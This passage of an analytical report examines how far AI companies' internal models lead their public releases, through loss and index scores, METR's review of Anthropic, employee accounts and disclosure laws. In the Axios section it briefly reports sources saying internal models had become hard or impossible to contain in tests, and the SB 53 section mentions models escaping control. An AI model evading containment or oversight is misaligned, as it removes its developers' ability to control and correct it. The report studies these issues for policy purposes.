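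| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models had nearly equal losses, but the last scored more than ten points higher than the first. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Judging by loss alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, and a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3.

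An unreleased model with a low loss is therefore best seen as a good starting point for further training. Anthropic's August model had a loss 0.010 below Fable 5.1's but scored barely higher on the index, perhaps because it had not yet received as much later training. The gain in ability from a given drop in loss also changes over time. METR found that OpenAI's loss began to fall four to ten times as fast in 2026, but that the rise in its models' scores on the public capabilities index did not speed up as much.

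Loss would be less trustworthy if companies had agreed to limit it. Larsen and colleagues describe a model trained never to write the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite, however capable it was at everything else. That trick would be easy to spot, but Kaplan worries about subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. A worse loss does a company almost no harm, because customers pay for the finished model, whereas a company that wanted a low capability score would have to weaken its product or lie.

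No such limit applied when OpenAI and Anthropic published their curves, so neither company had a reason to make its loss look worse than it was. That could change if limits were introduced, and Larsen and colleagues think auditors would then have to read the training code and data.

Training compute, another common stand-in for ability, has misled outsiders more. Kaplan revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders usually assumed. He thinks algorithmic progress has become a larger source of improvement than compute.

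### How much research AI does

Companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Staff often have access to models before the public does, so such figures partly reflect unreleased models. On 17 September Anthropic proposed three measures of this kind and described its methods so that other companies could use them (Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*):

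- **The share of AI research done by AI.** If it jumps when no new model has gone on sale, staff may have a stronger one. They may also have got better tools, or simply more used to delegating.
- **Oversight of AI agents.** This concerns how much agents do, and pass on to other agents, without a person checking. It is better evidence of how far a company trusts its models than of what they can do.
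- **The allocation of computing power.** A company that moves computing power from customers to research is probably building something it does not yet sell. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify.

The allocation figure depends on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a broad definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, because a company could relabel its work to escape a narrow one. For example, running an unreleased model for the company's own engineers could count as research, product development or ordinary office use, so two companies that do this to the same extent could report very different shares.

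Anthropic had published more specific numbers in June. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each merging eight times as much code as in earlier years, and admitted that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The accompanying chart marks both when staff got Mythos Preview and when it was announced, but quarterly data are too coarse to show whether output rose during the six weeks when the model was still secret.

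Tom's Hardware reports another of the June figures, from a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is better evidence of a model's ability than the volume of code, because Anthropic gave successive models the same kind of task. The June figures were all unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

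Economists' models can be used to estimate how much extra research results from extra code. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power *s* times the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − *s*. If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by 8ˢ, which is 2 when *s* is one third and 2.8 when *s* is one half. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried standard models of this kind and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

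Productivity surveys have a similar problem. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) estimated a median 3x change in their speed, but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work, depending on the question. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that claim literally, as equivalent to every employee working four hours for each hour on the clock, and finds it very unlikely.

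In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

A doubling in seven months is a large improvement, but it does not measure the effect of unreleased models alone. Better tools would also raise the rate, as would staff learning which tasks to hand over. Staff who trust the agents more may give them harder work, which would lower it. OpenAI could measure the capability gap on real research instead of benchmarks by giving the same research tasks to its public flagship and its best internal model in the same month.

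### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside look so far at a company's internal progress. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

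The commentator Markus Brinsa describes METR's access in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees got access to them. The dates let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but gave more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it checked records without test results of its own to compare them with.

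Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear criteria for success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Using the AECI alone, METR estimated that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included all developers' models, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

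Mythos Preview's high score left open whether progress had sped up for good. In June it looked like a single jump, after which the old rate of progress resumed. Scores for newer unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. An analyst who had only the public models would have had less reason to think the acceleration would last.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace had doubled, for example, Anthropic would have reached only 1.2 times its original pace without AI. But METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another described trying many ideas that would once have taken too long to implement.

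In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight. Even if staff answered sincerely, overall progress may only have doubled, because computing power also limits research.

### The private report and the public one

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

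"Less than 2" therefore accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but was misleading about how close that guess was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion nobody could have reached from the public report alone.

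This was the second time METR had criticised such a report. When METR (2026) reviewed the February edition, it agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. These reviews suggest that METR has not been very gentle with Anthropic, even though it needs the company's goodwill to get access.

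### What the inspectors may publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

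Both companies have also made longer-term arrangements for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
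| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over findings | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Evaluators publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | – | OpenAI can request one |

OpenAI's arrangement has an advantage because four organisations are less likely than one to miss a problem. Anthropic has other evaluators, but they get less access and weaker rights to publish. Much depends on how the companies interpret "narrow" and "confidential". Delays matter particularly for evidence about the capability gap, because a finding that an unreleased model is far ahead of the flagship is of little use to the public once that model is on sale.

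### Secrecy and checking

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone who wants AI development to slow, because publishing a faster method might speed up the whole industry. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

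The drawback is that readers have to trust METR's judgement, "much more than would be ideal" in METR's words. They can be fairly confident that METR saw real evidence and that Anthropic did not write the conclusions, but they can't tell whether another competent group would have interpreted the same evidence differently. That matters because METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

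A company can publish a loss or an index score to show that a model is better without revealing how it improved the model. Pachocki judged that the benefit of publishing OpenAI's losses outweighed the help to competitors, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Anthropic's index scores for three unreleased models came out only a month after METR's heavily redacted assessment.

Those scores allow a rough check on METR's main conclusion. Between June 2024 and February 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AECI rose by about 16 points a year. From Fable 5 in June 2026 to the unreleased model in November, it rose by 16.4 points in five months, two and a half times the earlier rate. That ratio overstates the later pace, because the comparison starts at one model's release and ends with a model not yet released. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5 for two months before its release,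 the ratio falls to about 1.8. METR's estimate of around 2 is between these two ratios.

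## Employees' accounts, interviews and estimates of the lag

Companies publish no measurements for most of their unreleased models, so outsiders depend on people who have used the models or know someone who has. These people can describe a model long before any score appears, but they are usually vague about the size of the gap, and many can't speak freely.

### The Axios report of 24 November

For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' researchers, that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

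Some sources thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and other fields. Outsiders would then see some of a model's output but could not use the model directly or test it against the flagship.

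An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills prints, neither company disputes that its unreleased models are far stronger. This is only weak confirmation, because a company has little to lose by not disputing such a claim.

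Patel took Anthropic's argument further a week later. He argues that if a company's safeguards are too weak to stop a customer from misusing a model, they are also too weak for the company to use the model to build its successor. He would forbid that use until the model had been on public sale for at least 90 days. But the two dangers are not quite the same, because an obedient model that would help a criminal make a weapon might be fairly safe for a company's own researchers to use.

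The Axios report gives little evidence of the size of the gap. It contains no scores, model names or dates, and no example of a task that the flagship failed and the unreleased model completed under the same conditions. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves. Its main concrete examples, the autumn's mathematical results, were already public.

The two dozen sources are also not all independent. If ten people at one company were all impressed by the same proof, their accounts show that many people there are impressed, but add little to what the proof shows about the model. The number of sources is therefore good evidence that the debate is real, but much weaker evidence that the gap is large.

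Anthropic's index scores, published ten days later, put its best internal model roughly three or four months of progress ahead of Fable 5.2, so the sources were right that Anthropic had a clearly stronger model. Whether it was "far" more powerful depends on how much models now improve in three or four months.

### What researchers expected companies to do

A year earlier, Field and colleagues had asked AI researchers whether developers who built AI that could significantly speed up AI research would release it or keep it internal, and what they would use it for. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and some of them thought it would vary by company.

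The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 17 out of 25 participants who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The more detailed count must classify at least seven of those 17 as mixed, unclear or in favour of public release. Both figures can be right, because someone can expect more models to stay internal without expecting all of them to. But the detailed count amounts to half of those who answered, while the abstract's figure is about two thirds of everyone interviewed. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts into these categories and did not measure whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

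Of the 182 researchers invited, about one in seven agreed to take part. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight from conference workshops, and ten from personal connections and recommendations. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time, and four others had previously worked at one. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, a result of one half would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

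The main reasons for expecting secrecy were competition, scarce computing power and security. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose by renting out that computing power for less than $1 million.

Participants gave several reasons besides the need for revenue to expect public release. Seven thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves, and six mentioned differences in business model and culture, such as Meta's tradition of openness. Four argued that customers with expertise in other fields would get more value from a model than an AI company could alone. Three doubted that a company could keep its advantage secret for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and rivals make the same discoveries.

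Later events have partly matched the interviewees' mixed answers. Some had described a compromise much like Anthropic's pairing of Fable 5 with the less restricted Mythos 5. The US government did intervene, but it restricted releases, the opposite of what the seven had expected. One year is too short to judge a forecast about models that could take over much more of the research.

### How many months ahead?

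People who estimate the lag often mean different things by it. Some compare the best internal model with the best public one. Others count the months a particular model spends inside the company before release, and still others estimate how much earlier employees learn things than outsiders do.

In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took this as a sign that no major leap was imminent. In the longer quotation that Willison reproduces, Murati presented the small gap as a good thing because it gave people time to prepare for more advanced AI.

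Yet OpenAI was already working on o1, its first reasoning model, which it released in September. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say o1 was secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed. They consider o1 much better than earlier models in some areas. Murati may have regarded it as unfinished research or been thinking of everyday use. Either way, anyone who relied on her remark would have been surprised a few months later.

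Estimates of the lag can vary widely depending on which version of a model is meant. In January 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, but the company had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The wait from training to release was two to five months if he meant the first version, and six to nine months if he meant the second.

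The AI Frontiers article by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney describes the lag only as "months". Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that also published the article. The two warned in August 2025 that the gap could widen, because the better a model gets at research, the more a company gains from keeping it to itself. They also mention a July 2025 leak that exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A large number of internal models does not imply a long lag, since many may be experiments or variants of one another.

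Around the same time, some forum users assumed that internal models were about six months ahead of public ones. Others objected that this was not true in general. An internal model might be several months ahead in mathematics, as OpenAI's olympiad model was, and still be a model nobody would choose for ordinary work.

The author of the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, from late June 2026, expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and worries about what this would mean if progress kept speeding up. The post borrows a forecast in which the best internal model of June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast. The author guesses that a model three months older would make it twice as fast, giving insiders an advantage of 1.4 to 1. Eight months later in the forecast, the figures are 84 and 9, so the same three-month lag gives insiders an advantage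 of more than 9 to 1.

The post also lists ways outsiders could fall behind even if models were released without a lag. Safeguards may block their work, prices or usage limits may keep them from running a model as much as employees do, and they may be unable to train it further for their own tasks. The author gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation to be widely released. Both companies have since released stronger models.

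Buck and Anders estimate a lag in knowledge. Buck thinks a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, would be as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that showed him all the semi-public information about AI from about 2.5 months in the future. The median answer from company staff he has asked is similar.

The 2.5 months measures how useful the job's information would be to Buck, not how far ahead internal models are. The crystal ball would show news from every company, whereas an employee learns mainly about one. An employee might know about their own company's models five months early and still find the job no more useful than seeing every company's news 2.5 months early. Buck also values details of safety training more than early knowledge of what a model can do. He is unusually well connected, so he would learn less from the job than most people would.

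Buck and Anders thought that competition had led companies to release models fairly soon after finishing them. They wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before it released Fable 5. They treated Mythos as only a partial exception, because Anthropic had at least published its test results soon after staff began using it. They expected employees' advantage to shrink at first, then grow if one company pulled far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals. Patel expects the wait before release to lengthen, because preparing a release takes effort that a leading company could spend on building the next model.

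| Source | Date | Estimate | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Mid-2024 | "Not that far ahead" | Models |
| Amodei's remark | January 2025 | 2–5 or 6–9 months | One model's wait from training to release |
| AI Frontiers | August 2025 | "Months" | Models' time inside the company |
| Forum users | 2025 | About 6 months, disputed | Models |
| Buck and Anders | Spring 2026 | 2.5 months | Knowledge |
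| *Model access for third-parties* | June 2026 | 3–6 months | Models (a forecast) |
| Mills's sources | November 2026 | "Far more powerful" | Models |

The first four estimates predate Mythos Preview, and none of the seven is a measurement. Buck would like someone to survey company staff properly. A survey could ask them when the public will be able to buy a model as good as the best one they use now. Later releases would then show whose answers were accurate.

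### Who talks, and what they have seen

Buck's acquaintances in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, though other researchers sometimes let slip what seem to be important secrets. Outsiders therefore hear authorised remarks, which are likely to suit the company, and leaks, which are likely to be dramatic enough for people to repeat.

Outside testers also face limits on what they can disclose, so their not mentioning a stronger model is poor evidence that there isn't one. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone who develops METR's evaluation methods thought they could share some things about its access to models but did not remember the exact policy. Another commenter pointed out that METR had publicly disclosed its access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards.

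People who talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. Those who told Axios that their companies' best models might be unfit for sale were speaking against their employers' commercial interests, which suggests they were sincere. But someone convinced that a model is dangerous may also overestimate what it can do. Academics may instead underestimate it. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism and that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the leading companies.

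Executives see more than most employees, but they also have more to gain from what they say. Remarks by two OpenAI executives suited the company's message at the time. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman predicted that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", just before OpenAI released Astra. Two years earlier, Murati had played down the gap while OpenAI was presenting gradual public access as part of its approach to safety.

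Employees can also mistake a bigger budget for a better model when they compare a large research run with an ordinary chat. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. Parekh calculates that a customer who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in that time. At the top public list price, the research run would cost about $1,250, so many companies could afford a similar run on the public flagship.

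Employees of an AI company may not have a good view of the whole field. Companies keep some projects secret from their own staff, and employees know about rivals' unreleased models mostly through gossip. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it. A reader commenting on *How useful is the information you get* adds that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside work on it. Such employees would underestimate what the public already has, and so overestimate the gap.

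Recent successes can sway anyone's judgement too much. In December 2024, a few days after the full release of o1, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that the company had already achieved AGI and that o1 made this "even more clear". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"* that Kazemi conceded in the same post that it was not better than every human at every task. Later that month, OpenAI previewed o3, which was much stronger.

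The Axios report appeared four days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People remember a result like that far more easily than the thousands of problems on which OpenAI's internal model had produced nothing to publish.

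## Reports that laws require about models used internally

A legal duty to report could reveal facts about unreleased models that companies don't publish and employees don't tell reporters. By late 2026 California and the European Union had rules that affect models used inside a company, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public that it has a model stronger than its flagship. Regulators are entitled to somewhat more information, but most of it concerns risk rather than ability.

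### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026. What outsiders can learn depends mostly on the law's definitions, which are reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company that only uses a model itself has not deployed it.

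Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The report covers only the model being deployed, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to mention Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.7.

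A restricted preview like Mythos Preview probably counts as deployment, because Project Glasswing's members used the model to secure their own software, not mainly to evaluate it. If the model was above the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report by the time members got access, but not during the weeks when only its staff were using it.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. An unreleased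 model could be far better than the flagship at mathematics without changing that assessment. The developer summarises only the assessments it has made, and the law does not require benchmark scores.

A developer can use a model internally and then announce it, all between two filing dates. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. With a filing about every 91 days, a given 42-day period has only about a 46% chance of including a filing date.

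The public can't see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about serious safety incidents. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover ordinary boasts about a model's ability, such as calling it a "step change".

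The computing threshold may exclude many important models. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were below it. If he counted operations as the law does, SB 53 requires neither a transparency report nor an internal-use summary for those models. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

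New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The original bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition. The New York law therefore has the same possible loophole at 10²⁶ operations.

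*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the two laws in January, before New York had completed its amendments, and found nearly identical provisions on internal use, including confidential quarterly summaries. New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The statement identifies the companies covered but does not list their internal models. New York allows 72 hours for reporting a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days, but lacks California's protections for employees who report dangers.

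The federal government may try to stop such laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers whose models could pose systemic risks can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they place such a model on the market, and update the report if the model's abilities change materially.

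Under Measure 7.1 of the code, the Model Report must cover the model's past and expected uses, among them any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The developer must also describe the versions it sells or uses, and how their risks differ. An internal version without safeguards should therefore appear in the report. Measure 7.3 requires a broad description of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. A careful reader at the AI Office might infer from this that a stronger model exists, but not how much stronger it is.

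The AI Office could measure the gap if it received a separate Model Report on the internal model, because these reports contain detailed test results. Its right to one depends on whether the AI Act applies to a model used only inside the company, which Pistillo calls an open question.

The argument that the EU AI Act does not cover models used only internally starts with the Act's wording. The Act applies to AI *systems* that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but to general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the market. Its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another exception covers models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

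Pistillo's most persuasive argument on the other side is that a company rarely uses a model on its own. Engineers connect it to tools, code and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system. Supplying a system for the company's own use counts as "putting into service", and under Recital 97 of the Act a model built into a system put into service "should be considered to be placed on the market". The European Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think the exemption for scientific research should not protect a company that uses a model to build its next commercial product.

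This reading seems stronger for a model that hundreds of engineers use every day than for one that a few researchers are still testing. It also depends on a connection with Europe, because the Act refers to use "in the Union". Nobody knows how regulators will interpret that phrase for a company whose internal model runs in the United States. Pistillo thinks the Act could apply if staff in Europe use the model, or even if they only use its output. A company might try to avoid the obligation by keeping the model and its output away from its European offices.

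If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office will mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Would it reveal a capability gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | By the time outsiders get the model | No, it covers only the model being deployed |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Only if the developer mentions it in a risk assessment |
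| RAISE internal-use summary | New York's Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Quarterly, under the law that takes effect in 2027 | Only if the developer mentions it in a risk assessment |
| EU Model Report | The EU's AI Office | When the model is placed on the market, with later updates | Yes, if internal use counts as placing a model on the market |

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that these laws share with a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025. They trace the gaps to product regulation, in which a company finishes a product, has it assessed and then sells it.

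SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to explain how they review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing or how much the company relies on the results. In California, the ambiguity affects the review more than the quarterly summaries, because developers must send those however much they use a model.

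The rules also assume a stable product, whereas a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under criteria the company wrote itself. The snapshots of Mythos Preview are a real example of how much versions of a model with the same name can differ.

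The third gap is that regulators know too little to ask the right questions. Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only if it already knew whom to ask. Firms as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to identify, but it is harder to learn which models they have. The bill's main penalty would apply only once the model left the company. California and New York also receive summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to check them.

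Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They say that under the law, companies are trusted to manage risks and disclose evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. But they think California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models, so this verification is still mostly at the planning stage.

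Kwon and Casper list possible remedies without endorsing any one of them. A law could apply to any model that does important work for the company, whatever the company calls that work, but regulators would have to rely on the company to describe the work. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could also demand the underlying test data in confidence, as they do in the banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical industries.

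In September 2026 California passed laws to certify independent organisations that review AI models and to set standards for AI auditors (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). In November the governor's office recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and transparency about AI that automates AI research (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, independent testers would see a model before any customer did. The recommendations are not law, and the testers might not be free to publish what they found.

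### A list of what to disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions that companies should answer about models they use internally. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Four concern capabilities:

- How is the internal model related to the public ones? It might be a fine-tuned version of one, for example, or a model from which the company distilled one.
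- How does it score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-bench Pro?
- What share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month?
- Broadly, how do its abilities differ from those of public models in important fields such as cyberattacks?

The last question is directly about the capability gap, and Charnock and colleagues count it among the four disclosures on the list that they would prioritize. They think answering it would add little burden for companies, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies already cover some internal models that are more capable or riskier than public ones.

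The question about computing power can fail to reveal a stronger unreleased model, because Charnock and colleagues count any model that does sensitive work such as AI research as internally deployed, even if customers can use it too. Suppose a company does 90% of its internal computing with its public flagship and 10% with a stronger secret model, all for AI research. It would answer 100%, the same as if it had no secret model. The share that goes to *unreleased* models would be much more informative.

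Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a regular report to a section in each system card, because a company that releases nothing publishes no system card. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

### Mythos Preview against the list

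Anthropic published much of this information about Mythos Preview well before Fable 5 reached the public in June.

| Item | Published before general release? | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to public models | In part | A new class of model; the leaked draft put it in a larger tier than Opus |
| Benchmark scores | Yes | Many, including SWE-bench Pro |
| Share of internal computing | Apparently not | Wide internal use and a fourfold productivity estimate, but no share |
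| Differences in ability | Yes | A large lead in cybersecurity, and later a direct comparison with Opus 4.7 |

The other two figures are poor substitutes for the missing share of computing power, which would have shown how far Anthropic was relying on a model that nobody else had. Staff can use a model widely for small tasks, and their productivity estimates are unreliable. Charnock and colleagues cite the wide use and the productivity estimate as evidence that companies can disclose such information, but give no example of a company publishing the share.

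The proposal's other weakness is timing. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Moving staff to a much stronger model is surely a significant change, so under the proposal Anthropic should have reported it around 24 February. If it had waited for the 90-day limit instead, it could have reported as late as 25 May, well after the actual announcement. The proposal would therefore have informed the public sooner only if Anthropic had promptly applied the "significant change" trigger, which Charnock and colleagues admit needs a clearer definition.

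Mythos Preview is also an easier test than OpenAI's internal research prototype, because Anthropic wanted to announce it. The public learned of OpenAI's prototype only through a security incident. A 90-day limit would have made more difference for the prototype, since no launch was coming that would have prompted OpenAI to publish anything.

### Trade secrets, racing and burden

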